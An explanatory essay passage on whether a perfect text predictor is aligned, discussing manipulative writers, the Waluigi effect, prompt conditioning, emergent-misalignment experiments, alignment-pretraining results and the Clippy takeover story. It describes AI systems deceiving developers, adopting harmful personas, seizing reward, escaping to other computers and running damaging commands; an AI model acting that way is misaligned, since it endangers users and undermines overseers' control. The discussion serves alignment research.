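A Scientist AI would also not replace most uses of language models, such as drafting letters or writing software. Bengio and colleagues propose using it to help scientists, to help research safer AI, and to check the actions of other AI systems. When checking actions, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the risk was too high. This requires reliable probabilities only for a limited set of harms, so it is a less demanding test of the idea than a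 system that can identify what is true on any subject.

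## Deceptive and manipulative writers, and whether a prompt can exclude them

Most people who write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis believe it, but other writers knowingly make false claims or choose their words to manipulate the reader. Web text includes fake reviews, fraudulent investment tips, propaganda, and letters from people posing as lonely widowers. A perfect predictor continues each of these as its writer would have.

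### Copying a purpose without having it

Suppose the owner of some nearly worthless mining shares sends out a newsletter recommending them, hoping to sell when the price rises. The owner chooses each sentence to make readers buy, opening with a geologist's report, leaving out the company's debts, and ending with a claim that the price will double by Friday. Because the sentences were chosen this way, a system can predict them well only if its predictions reflect what would make a reader buy. The system itself gains nothing from a sale. Given the opening of an honest warning about the same company, it would continue the warning just as accurately.

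If someone samples the rest of the newsletter, a reader who acts on it can still lose money, because the shares are no better than if the owner had finished it. The text can also adapt to the reader. If the reader replies that they can't afford the shares, the reply becomes part of the text, and the most accurate continuation is whatever an experienced swindler would say next.

Predicted text can cause some harms without a real person behind it. It could persuade someone with diabetes to stop taking insulin, or it could ruin a neighbour's reputation. Other harms do need a real person. If the predictor makes up a bank account number, a transfer to it will probably fail.

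This is consistent with Finnveden's no-freedom argument, because all the manipulation comes from the writers. The risk to the reader depends on how often such writers turn up.

### Inferring who is writing

The opening of a text rarely settles who wrote it, so the best prediction averages over the possible writers. Let $c$ be the text so far, $x$ the next passage and $w$ a possible writer. Then

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_w P(w \mid c)\,P(x \mid c, w).$$

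The weight $P(w \mid c)$ on each writer changes as the text goes on. By Bayes' rule, each new passage multiplies the odds between two writers by the ratio of their probabilities of writing it.

Suppose 5% of the people who write a certain kind of financial advice are manipulative, and the text then contains passages, such as a false deadline, that a manipulative writer is four times as likely to produce as an honest one.

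| Such passages so far | Odds of a manipulative writer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 77% |

After three passages, the predictor mostly writes as a manipulator would. This prediction is correct, because 77% of texts that begin this way come from manipulators.

Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* describes language models in much the same way, as mixtures of characters whose weights depend on the prompt. Nardo added in the comments that one can divide the same predictor into characters in more than one way. For human-written text, a natural way to divide it is by actual writer, and the predictions are the same whichever division one uses.

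### The claim that text drifts towards bad characters

The table takes the three passages as given. If a program instead samples each passage from the predictor and adds it to the text, suspicious passages appear only as often as the mixture implies.

Suppose a manipulative writer includes a false deadline on 40% of pages and an honest writer includes a questionable one on 10%. With a 5% weight on the manipulator, the predictor produces a deadline with a probability of $0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.1$, or 11.5%. If it does, the manipulator's weight rises to 17.4%. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 3.4%. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is exactly 5%. The same holds for any kind of passage. Writing $m$ for the manipulative writer,

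$$\sum_x P(x \mid c)\,P(m \mid c, x) = \sum_x P(m, x \mid c) = P(m \mid c).$$

If the two kinds of writer keep differing in how they write, a long enough text shows which kind it comes from, and the weight on the manipulative writer ends up close to 0 or close to 1. The average weight has to stay at 5%, so about 5% of long runs settle on the manipulative writer and 95% on the honest one. In the prize-box game, the imitator was misled about hidden facts because it read its own samples as a real writer's words, but reading them that way doesn't change this average.

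Nardo was much more pessimistic and conjectured that a long enough conversation will eventually turn bad. Nardo's essay calls a well-behaved character a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after two Nintendo characters. Polite text never rules out a waluigi, because a waluigi can pretend to be a luigi indefinitely, but a single rude line rules out a luigi for good, because a luigi never behaves like a waluigi.

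Readers found the mistake with a small example. Suppose a luigi always outputs "A", a waluigi outputs "A" or "B" with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of 50%. Each "A" doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, so the chance that the next output is "B" shrinks with every "A". As the text gets longer, the chance that it contains a "B" approaches 50% but never exceeds it.

The same is true of the 5% manipulator. Suppose this writer has a 10% chance of revealing the manipulation on any given page, and that honest writers never produce such a page. The chance that the first page is a revealing one is then 0.5%. If it stayed at 0.5%, more than 99% of runs would contain a revealing page within a thousand pages. But every clean page is evidence of honesty, and after 20 clean pages the chance for the next page is down to about 0.06%. Over an endless text, the chance that a revealing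 page ever appears is 5%.

The essay was right that the weight on the manipulator falls slowly and rises quickly. It usually falls a little, from 5% to 4.5% after the first page, and occasionally jumps straight to 100%. The many small falls exactly balance the rare jumps. Nardo largely accepted the correction.

The result also holds for characters who change. If a kindly doctor turns out to be a poisoner in one out of ten novels with a given opening, the same will happen in one out of ten novels sampled from the predictor with that opening.

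A commenter then argued that the conjecture still holds for models that see only a limited stretch of text. If the model in the "A" and "B" example sees just the last ten letters, the waluigi's weight can never fall below 1 in 1,025, because the model no longer sees older evidence of good behaviour. If a waluigi also keeps writing "B" after its first "B", the model will eventually get stuck writing "B". Nardo agreed but added that such a model could get stuck in another way first, for instance by repeating one word forever. A perfect predictor uses the whole preceding text, so it has neither problem.

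The essay's observations came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes became hostile to users and, according to the essay, never turned friendly again. The chatbot was not a perfect predictor, and people tend to post the conversations that go wrong. One commenter suspected that the examples of quick changes were cherry-picked.

A separate essay, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, distinguishes this conjecture from the Waluigi effect itself, which is that asking for a trait makes its opposite easier to bring out. One reason to expect the effect is that people tend to write rules where others break them. A forum banner that forbids discussion of pink elephants suggests that somebody there has been discussing them. A perfect predictor could well show the same effect. If prohibitions on lying mostly appear in stories about liars, a prompt that forbids lying will increase the weight the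 predictor gives to a liar before it samples any text. The size of the increase depends on what people have written, and can't be worked out from a general argument.

### When users supply part of the text

The 5% average holds only while every passage comes from the predictor. A user can raise the weight to 77% immediately by typing three manipulative passages. Someone who wants help with a fraud might do this on purpose, but a user can also raise the weight by accident. Suppose a pensioner tells an online adviser about their savings, mentions living alone, and asks how to transfer the money today. If conversations like this appear mostly in records of fraud, the pensioner's words raise the probability that the adviser is a swindler.

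Choosing between samples can also raise the average weight on the manipulative writer. Suppose a marketing assistant generates ten versions of the next page and, if any have a deadline, keeps one of those because it reads better. At least one version will have a deadline about 71% of the time. After a single choice, the average weight rises from 5% to about 13%, even though the assistant wrote nothing and every version was an unaltered sample from the predictor.

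### Choosing the writer with a prompt

Prompts can also make bad writers less likely. Hubinger and colleagues propose using prompts whose most likely writers are people doing careful, useful work. Suppose a certain journal's header appears a hundred times as often on texts by honest medical writers as on texts by manipulative ones. Putting that header at the top of the prompt would lower the weight on manipulative writers from 5% to about 0.05%.

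Hubinger and colleagues consider it fairly safe to predict text written only by humans, even quite unusual ones. But they are concerned with catastrophes, and a fraudulent newsletter can do a lot of damage without causing a catastrophe. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, adds that a prompt selects outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they achieve a goal. A request for a lot of paperclips produces an outcome in which someone buys them in a shop. By the same reasoning, a request for a persuasive fundraising letter produces one that a charity might send, rather than the most persuasive letter possible.

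Finding prompts that work is hard, partly because people write jokes and fiction in the form of serious documents. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a real book or of an April Fools' post. They suggest adding observations that don't fit a joke, such as that the post stays up for several days, it did not appear on 1 April, other sources analyse it in detail, and researchers endorse it with cryptographic signatures. They expect this to solve the problem in the long run. But each added observation makes the whole prompt rarer, and a determined hoaxer can invent endorsements.

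A deeper difficulty is that a prompt can contain only text, and dishonest writers try to make their text look honest. Suppose 2% of honest financial writers and 6% of manipulative ones state that they have no financial interest in the shares they recommend. Adding that statement to the prompt raises the probability of a manipulative writer from 5% to 14%. Nardo's essay makes a similar point about opening a prompt with a promise that the story that follows is completely true. The promise is part of the story, so the predictor treats it as evidence of truth only to the extent that stories with such promises tend to be true.

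Signals that writers can't control work better. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers insert tags with the true date and web address into the training text, and never insert a false one. If the tags appear at random points, someone could also open a tag after a suspicious passage and see how much probability the predictor gives to websites known for fraud. But a web address doesn't show the writer's motive, and dishonest people sometimes write for respectable newspapers.

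Making a prompt more demanding can eventually backfire. Suppose it describes a doctor who has cured ten thousand patients without a single failure. If one in a million honest medical writers would write this, and one in a thousand manipulative writers would, the description raises the probability that the writer is manipulative from 5% to 98%. Nardo gives the example of a prompt that describes "Jane" as perfectly honest, with an IQ of 9000. Real descriptions of clever people don't look like this, so the text is probably fiction, and clever characters in bad fiction often make stupid mistakes. An accurate predictor would therefore make Jane less reliable than a character described more modestly.

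Hubinger and colleagues describe other ways a strange prompt can mislead a predictor. If the prompt's details contradict each other, the predictor may treat it as fiction. If nobody would write the prompt except to instruct a language model, the predictor may treat it as part of a collection of prompts and continue with more instructions instead of an answer. They worry most about prompts so remarkable that an AI is the most likely author, which is a different problem from human dishonesty.

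The remedy for all these difficulties is to ask for something that honest people often write. This works well for a leaflet on high blood pressure but badly for a result that nobody has yet achieved, because nearly everyone who has claimed such a result was joking, mistaken or lying.

### What fine-tuned models infer about a character

Hubinger and colleagues treat fine-tuning, a short period of further training on selected examples, as another way to condition a predictor. Experiments on fine-tuned models therefore give some evidence of how real systems infer a character from its behaviour.

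In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained as an assistant, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had selected, and 6% on 48 they had preregistered. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

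The control suggests that the model's behaviour depended on why someone would write such code. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) gives the explanation that follows. An assistant that inserts security holes is probably malicious or sarcastic, so training on its answers strengthens those traits, and they show up on every topic. A teacher who writes the same code for a course has neither trait. The paper notes that this explanation doesn't predict how coherent the resulting character will be, or whether it accounts for everything the model does.

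In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the effect in subjects far from code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics, with 6,000 questions for each. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, although a reward carries far less information than a written example.

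Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Strengthening one feature, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code. This quick reversal is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning changes how likely the model is to play each of the characters it could already play, but doesn't prove it.

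If the character was there before fine-tuning, it may have come from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on four openly available models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, 17–35% of responses were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on harmless answers on the same subjects. The researchers then searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features responsible for the misalignment. Many of these pages described villains, domination and coercive control, and many came from fan sites and opinion blogs.

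Fine-tuning on those human-written pages did not reliably reproduce the effect. No model gave misaligned answers more than 4.6% of the time, and many of the responses became incoherent. After fine-tuning on questions and answers that another language model wrote from the same material, the largest of the four models gave misaligned responses 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the format or the machine-generated wording made the difference. They also didn't have the models' real training data, so they can't show that villain stories taught the models these characters.

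Other results are evidence against a simple persona explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data. They measured resemblance using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, and the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misalignment by about half. Li and colleagues argue that a model that had adopted an evil persona would not show this dependence on distance, and that models prompted to play one don't. The two accounts may be compatible, because a person who gives deliberately harmful medical advice is more likely to give harmful financial advice than to mistranslate a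 text on purpose.

Nadaf's own experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model gave mixed results. Nadaf identified a part of the model's internal activity that differed between a reckless speaker and a cautious one, and blocked it throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, while blocking an equally large random part changed almost nothing. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the block may have removed its ability to portray any bad character. The security-course control did not work in this model either. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the course version.

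Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, came closest to testing a prompt, because they did no training. They put the same eight pieces of dangerous advice into prompts for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, either as the assistant's earlier answers in a pattern to continue or as documents to consult, and then asked it unrelated questions. Misaligned responses were more common when the advice appeared as earlier answers, by 30 percentage points for financial advice and 32 points for extreme sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%, but adding a request to continue in the same style raised it from 0% to 68% for financial documents. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 11 points for financial advice, and several other models showed none.

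A perfect predictor should also distinguish between a deceptive writer and someone quoting one. A police report that quotes a swindler is still written by a police officer, so a predictor that continued it as if the swindler had written it would be making an error. If real models came closer to this standard, people could quote harmful text in a prompt more safely.

These experiments don't show how far a perfect predictor would shift. All the models had already been trained as assistants, and nobody compared their answers with what people write. Most people who write insecure code are careless or in a hurry, and few admire dictators. A misalignment rate of 20% therefore looks much too high as a prediction about human programmers. It might be more reasonable as a prediction about fictional assistants that sabotage their users.

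### Whether a good prompt makes the objective aligned

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* restates the outer alignment problem for predictors as the questions of whether the training text represents the world well enough and whether the resulting distribution is favourable enough for carefully written prompts to give good results. Under this framing, the prompt is part of what has to be aligned.

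Finding a good prompt doesn't change the loss. The same predictor still writes a sound leaflet after one prompt and the fraudulent newsletter after another, and training rewards it equally for both. Under Hubinger's original definition, outer alignment depends on the objective's optimal models, so a good prompt doesn't change the result. The result can be better if the predictor is judged by its purpose, because that purpose may involve only a few carefully chosen prompts.

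Someone has to know that the prompts are good, and the output is weak evidence that they are. A skilled swindler's first page looks much like an honest adviser's. Tags and comparisons with known sources help, but they require work that training on prediction neither includes nor rewards.

Whether a prompt can exclude manipulative writers also depends on who controls the rest of the text. Suppose a developer's prompt lowers the probability of a manipulative writer from 5% to 0.1%, and users then add passages that a manipulative writer would be four times as likely to produce as other writers would. A manipulative writer becomes more likely than not after five such passages, compared with three without the developer's prompt, so reducing the odds about fiftyfold delays this by only two passages.

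A prompt may exclude deceptive and manipulative writers well enough for a researcher who writes every prompt and samples a page at a time. Excluding them is much harder for a company that lets the public type anything. A lower loss would not solve the problem, because a perfect predictor already infers the writer as well as the text allows. The company would have to control the text or train the model for something other than prediction.

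## Fiction about hostile AI, AI-written text and the choice of training data

So far, the possible writers have been people writing as themselves. A prompt can also identify the speaker as an AI, as the prompts of most chat assistants do. The predictor then has to draw on what people have written about AIs, including manuals, news reports, research on how AI systems might deceive their developers, and decades of novels in which a computer turns against its crew.

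If a ship's computer locks the crew out of the bridge in 30% of the texts with a certain opening, a perfect predictor given that opening will write the lockout in 30% of its samples. That is fine in a novel, but not if the predictor's output controls the doors of a real ship.

### The story of Clippy

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) imagines an AI that goes badly wrong after reading about a hostile AI. The system, called HQU, trains on games, on predicting text, and on tasks on live websites. It processes an old web page about "Clippy", an AI that behaves well at first and later turns on people in order to make paperclips. Clippy's training sounds like HQU's own, and the idea "I am Clippy" slightly improves HQU's predictions, so HQU gives it a probability of perhaps 0.001%. If HQU were Clippy, it could seize control of its own reward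 and gain so much reward that even this tiny probability shifts its choices. HQU begins to act a little like Clippy and treats this behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy. The probability climbs to 0.1% and keeps rising, until HQU breaks into another computer through a badly written web form and copies itself there.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate the story as an argument about systems that only imitate human text:

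1. The imitator comes to believe that its recent outputs belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI.
2. It continues as it expects the story to continue.
3. In the story, the AI takes control of humanity and causes its extinction, so the imitator does the same.

They add that Branwen thinks this is plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

In the story, HQU's probability for the hostile character climbs mostly because HQU picks actions for their reward. A pure predictor that put 0.001% on a hostile character would write as that character in one sample out of 100,000, however much the character stood to gain. Its own samples would not raise that probability on average either, for the same reason that they don't raise the average weight on a manipulative writer.

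Cohen and Hutter make two objections to the restated argument. The first is that step 1 is unlikely unless someone arranges it, as happened with a program called ChaosGPT. The training text came from humans on Earth, so a good predictor has no reason to prefer the theory that the text comes from inside a story about a superintelligence. The second is that even if step 1 happens, the predictor is imitating a person writing a story, and that person doesn't know how to take over the world. The text will therefore describe a strategy that works in the story but not in reality. They point out that if you wrote such a story, your character would not take over the world even if its actions went to an internet terminal as you typed.

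The second objection holds even if the predictor could find a plan that works, because the best prediction of a novel contains the plan the novelist would have written, including its flaws.

### The same story with a live terminal

Cohen and Hutter mention the terminal only briefly. If a program read the predictor's output and ran every computer command it found, most fiction would give it nothing to run, because "the AI slipped past the firewall" isn't a command. But some novelists know computing, and the corpus also contains security manuals and records of real break-ins. Many people can write the one line that deletes every file on a badly protected server, and a character doesn't need a plan for world domination to type it. The objection therefore holds for extinction, which is what Cohen and Hutter wrote about, but it doesn't rule out ordinary damage.

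Connecting the predictor to a real terminal also changes the text it has to continue. In a novel, the villain's first guess at a password can succeed because the novelist invents what the terminal displays, whereas a real terminal returns an error message. After a few pages of error messages, the text looks less like a novel and more like a record of somebody at a keyboard, so the most accurate continuation is what that person would try next. The connected predictor would therefore probably be about as capable as a competent human intruder, which makes it more dangerous than a predictor that writes like a novelist.

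Cohen and Hutter's first objection is weaker for such systems too. Their imitator needed someone to deliberately prompt it with the start of a story about a superintelligence. A log in which an AI receives a goal, a set of tools and a warning not to exceed its permissions could be the start of either a real engineering record or a thriller. A perfect predictor would weigh the two by how often people write each. Nobody has measured those frequencies for the prompts developers use, and they would depend on small details of wording.

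Both objections assume that the author is human. If the predictor infers that an AI wrote the text, it will no longer limit the plan to what a human could devise.

### When another AI is the likely author

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to illustrate the problem. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from a pair of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, the same will happen with essays, proofs and research papers, so asking a predictor for better work will increasingly mean asking it to predict what an AI would write.

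Suppose AIs write 5% of the papers in some field, and one in ten AI papers has no mistakes, compared with one in a thousand human papers. If a prompt establishes that a paper has no mistakes, the odds that an AI wrote it increase by a factor of 100, which raises the probability from 5% to 84%.

Hubinger and colleagues saw a small sign of this in an OpenAI model, which ended an article on the future of AI by attributing it to an AI writer. When they asked for the author at the top of the article instead, the model named "Sophia", so the text in between may have led it to name an AI. They caution that the model's assistant training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

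Most text by existing AIs is no more dangerous than text by people. Hubinger and colleagues worry about prompts so remarkable that their most likely author is a hostile superintelligence. Suppose the prompt is a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated next month. Human researchers manage this in time in one in 100 million possible histories. In one in a million, a hostile AI already exists in secret and publishes a false solution to win people's trust. The hostile AI is then 100 times as likely to be the author, so almost every sample will be a prediction of what it would write. This matters even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, because it would also be unwise to take advice from a human researcher who was trying hard to write what such an AI would write.

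A predictor can assign significant probability to a hostile superintelligence having written its prompt, even if none contributed to its training text. For a *perfect* predictor, that probability depends on how one defines the process it matches. If the process is what people and machines had written by 2020, the probability is zero. Under Finnveden's measure over possible histories, it is tiny but not zero, and a sufficiently improbable prompt can make a hostile superintelligence the most likely author.

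Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. The prompt could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, so that nobody is likely to build a powerful AI. But this doesn't rule out an AI that already exists and could have faked the news of the disaster, so no prompt can lower the risk below a certain level. Training only on older text would reduce that minimum risk, but would leave out recent knowledge. Splitting the work among many modest prompts keeps each one plausible, but if each run has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of imitating a hostile AI, we should expect about one such run in every thousand. The last remedy is to ask only for work that people would plausibly have done, which is the safest of these options but gives up the superhuman results that made the plan attractive.

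### How much of the web AI now writes

A developer could instead try to train only on human writing. This was easier when people wrote almost all web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, covering the period since January 2019. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

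Other estimates are much lower. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, and on over a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT. The second figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew Research Center notes make up 10–15% of each sample and aren't a random subset.

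Part of the gap between 10% and 24% probably comes from how the two teams handled detection errors. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that one detection program flagged. Visokay and colleagues combine two programs, correct for wrongly flagged human pages and missed AI pages, and leave out very short pages. Language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues cover all languages and find that AI text is more common in English. Their margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, seems too narrow to reflect all the uncertainty. For 2019, when there was hardly any AI text, their corrected method still gives an AI share of 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on the type of site.

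AI text is also spread unevenly. The same team estimates that AI wrote or edited 27.5% of pages on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, compared with 11.6% of pages on the most prominent sites. Bestvater and colleagues found it on about 1% of pages from American universities and government bodies. A developer can therefore avoid much of it by choosing sources carefully.

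Removing the rest is harder, because detectors make mistakes. If 24% of pages contain AI text, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 3% of the pages left after filtering still contain AI text. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that a model trained on cleaned data would learn never to predict an AI author, but they point out that any AI text that slips through contradicts that rule. A perfect predictor of the filtered pages would predict AI text about 3% of the time, and much more often for the kinds of text that AIs write best. Even a flawless filter would keep text that a hostile AI could have persuaded people to write.

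### Training on documents about good and bad AIs

Another approach is to leave AIs in the data and change how the data portray them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this matters. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, using four different mixes of data:

- The unfiltered mix was ordinary web text with some higher-quality material.
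- The filtered mix left out documents that discussed AI or portrayed non-human minds as evil, such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9% of the main web text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- The third mix was unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave.
- The fourth was unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well.

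Other language models wrote the synthetic documents as research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film plots. The test had 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario, and held out the other 1,503. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and recorded how often it favoured the misaligned action.

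| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The researchers then gave all four models the same assistant training, using about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The difference remained after this training, but the training was much lighter than that used by leading companies and mostly aimed to prevent misuse by people rather than misconduct by AIs.

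Tice and colleagues call the harmful version of this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", meaning that training on text about misaligned AIs makes a model less aligned. Their results support this only in part. Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding millions of documents about misbehaving AIs raised the misalignment rate by only six points on the matching scenarios and not at all on the held-out ones. After assistant training, the model trained on those documents behaved better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. The helpful documents fit this explanation, since many of them describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it.

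Tice and colleagues also tried classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous character. Both helped little and worked much worse than the main set of documents. They think the main set may have worked better because it resembled the test, or because most of the text in stories is plot and scenery. The helpful documents did not prevent emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

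Some of these scores are hard to interpret because each question had only two options. A model that chose at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers presented each question in both orders. Scores of 45% and 51% could therefore come from a model with almost no preference, whereas 9% shows a clear one. A choice between two written actions is also weak evidence of what a model would do over hours of work with real tools, which models of this size can't do. Training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run and measure how much the results vary by chance.

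The results also show that these models were far from perfect predictors. In the third mix, each matching scenario was described in thousands of documents, all of which had the AI choose the misaligned action. A predictor that treated the test question as one more such document would have chosen that action nearly every time, but the model trained on this mix chose it 51% of the time. A perfect predictor might instead recognise a multiple-choice question and predict the answer that writers of such questions usually mark as correct.

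### Whether a perfect predictor would see through the curation

Developers might filter training data to stop a model from producing certain text, or to change what it infers about the world. With a perfect predictor, the first aim succeeds, at least for prompts that still occur in the filtered data, because a page the filter always removes has zero probability in the process that the predictor matches. For the second aim, a developer might delete every page that calls the alignment problem unsolved, hoping that the predictor will then expect a solution. Hubinger and colleagues note that this fails if the model simply learns to predict the filtering. A perfect predictor would do so, because the filter is part of the process that produces its training data. It would predict pages that pass the filter rather than pages from a world where somebody has solved the problem.

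Filtering can also remove the text from which the model would learn how to behave. If no document in the corpus shows an AI speaking, a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" lies outside the training distribution, so the loss does not determine the response. This may be one reason adding good examples worked better than filtering alone. Tice and colleagues likewise suspect that their model trained on filtered data had learned too little about how AIs act when the stakes are high.

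Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data, and describe how a real model could still miss a good target. In Bayesian inference, under some technical conditions, a solution with loss $\ell$ and complexity $\lambda$ gets a penalty of roughly

$$n\ell + \lambda \log n$$

after $n$ training samples, and the solution with the lowest penalty is preferred. Suppose a simple, misaligned solution has a loss 0.001 nats higher than the intended one, but its complexity is lower by 100. The simple solution then wins until there are about 1.4 million samples. Nobody knows how closely ordinary training follows this rule. A perfect predictor avoids the problem by definition, so well-chosen data could be enough for a perfect predictor and still fail for a real model.

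Added documents have the opposite weakness, because better prediction may undo their effect. Suppose AIs misbehave in 40% of natural documents and in none of the synthetic ones, and a certain prompt is 100 times as likely to come from a synthetic source as from a natural one. A perfect predictor will then portray a misbehaving AI about 0.4% of the time. If the user adds a detail that is 10,000 times as common in natural documents, such as a forum signature, the natural source becomes 100 times as likely as the synthetic one, and the rate rises to almost 40%. A weaker model that couldn't tell the two sources apart would continue to behave well. For the additions to remain effective with a perfect predictor, they would have to be indistinguishable from natural text, or the developer would have to control the prompt.

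Tagging makes the distinction explicit. Korbak and colleagues worked on building human preferences into pretraining in 2023. In one of their methods, an automatic scorer rates each passage and puts a marker for good or bad text in front of it. The model learns from both kinds, and the developer later starts every prompt with the marker for good text. For a perfect predictor, Bayes' rule gives the effect on a passage $x$ after a context $c$:

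$$P(x \mid c, \text{good}) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,P(\text{good} \mid c, x)}{P(\text{good} \mid c)}.$$

If 5% of financial advice is manipulative, and the scorer approves 99% of honest passages but only 5% of manipulative ones, the marker lowers the share of manipulation from 5% to about 0.3%. But the marker selects text the scorer would approve of, which isn't always good text. The remaining manipulation is the kind the scorer wrongly approved, and a perfect predictor will reproduce it accurately.

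Later work gives some support for keeping bad text and labelling it or putting it in context. Tice and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models that had seen toxic text during pretraining ended up safer. They still see a place for filtering, because other studies have used it to keep models ignorant of chosen technical subjects, and developers might want to do the same with detailed accounts of how people monitor an AI's reasoning. They suggest combining the methods by adding good examples, putting natural discussion of misalignment in context, and filtering out only the most harmful material.

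Choosing the data answers the complaint that human text contains too much that nobody should want copied, but it changes the target and not the loss function. A perfect predictor of the third mix in the experiment would satisfy the objective as well as a perfect predictor of the fourth. If one counts the choice of target distribution as part of outer alignment, as Treutlein does, curation can make prediction outer aligned for a given purpose. The people who choose the data then have to decide what the model should do. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could align a model with the values of bad actors. Well-meaning curators can also make mistakes. If their example documents show an AI that always reports problems to its operator, even fraud that the operator is committing, a perfect predictor will learn that too.

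## The argument that faithful imitation of humans limits the harm

Even uncurated text comes from humans, and there are some things no human has ever done. Cohen and Hutter argue from this that a system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction, however advanced it became. Their paper was circulating by April 2024 and appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025.

### The argument and its limits

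The main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of leaving everyone else defenceless.
2. If somebody did gain such control, they would very probably not accept human extinction, because very few people would.
3. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
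4. A highly advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
5. So it will very probably not take control and let humanity die out.

If the imitator is a perfect predictor and a program samples its outputs, the fourth premise holds by definition, at least for prompts that people could have written.

The conclusion covers only total control followed by extinction. People have robbed pensioners, blackmailed politicians and started wars, so a system that did these things could still be an excellent imitation. It could also repeat common medical errors. Someone might cause extinction without first gaining control, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. No human has done that either, so a similar argument applies, but it would need its own defence.

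Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning reinforcement learning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

### Ability and willingness

The first two premises concern different probabilities:

$$P(\text{control and extinction}) = P(\text{control}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{control}).$$

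History seems to show that the first factor is tiny. But in a 2024 online discussion of Cohen and Hutter, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has ever had the power to control humanity, so there is no data on what a person would do with it. Barnett agreed that imitation is probably safe, but only because he doubted that it would make a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

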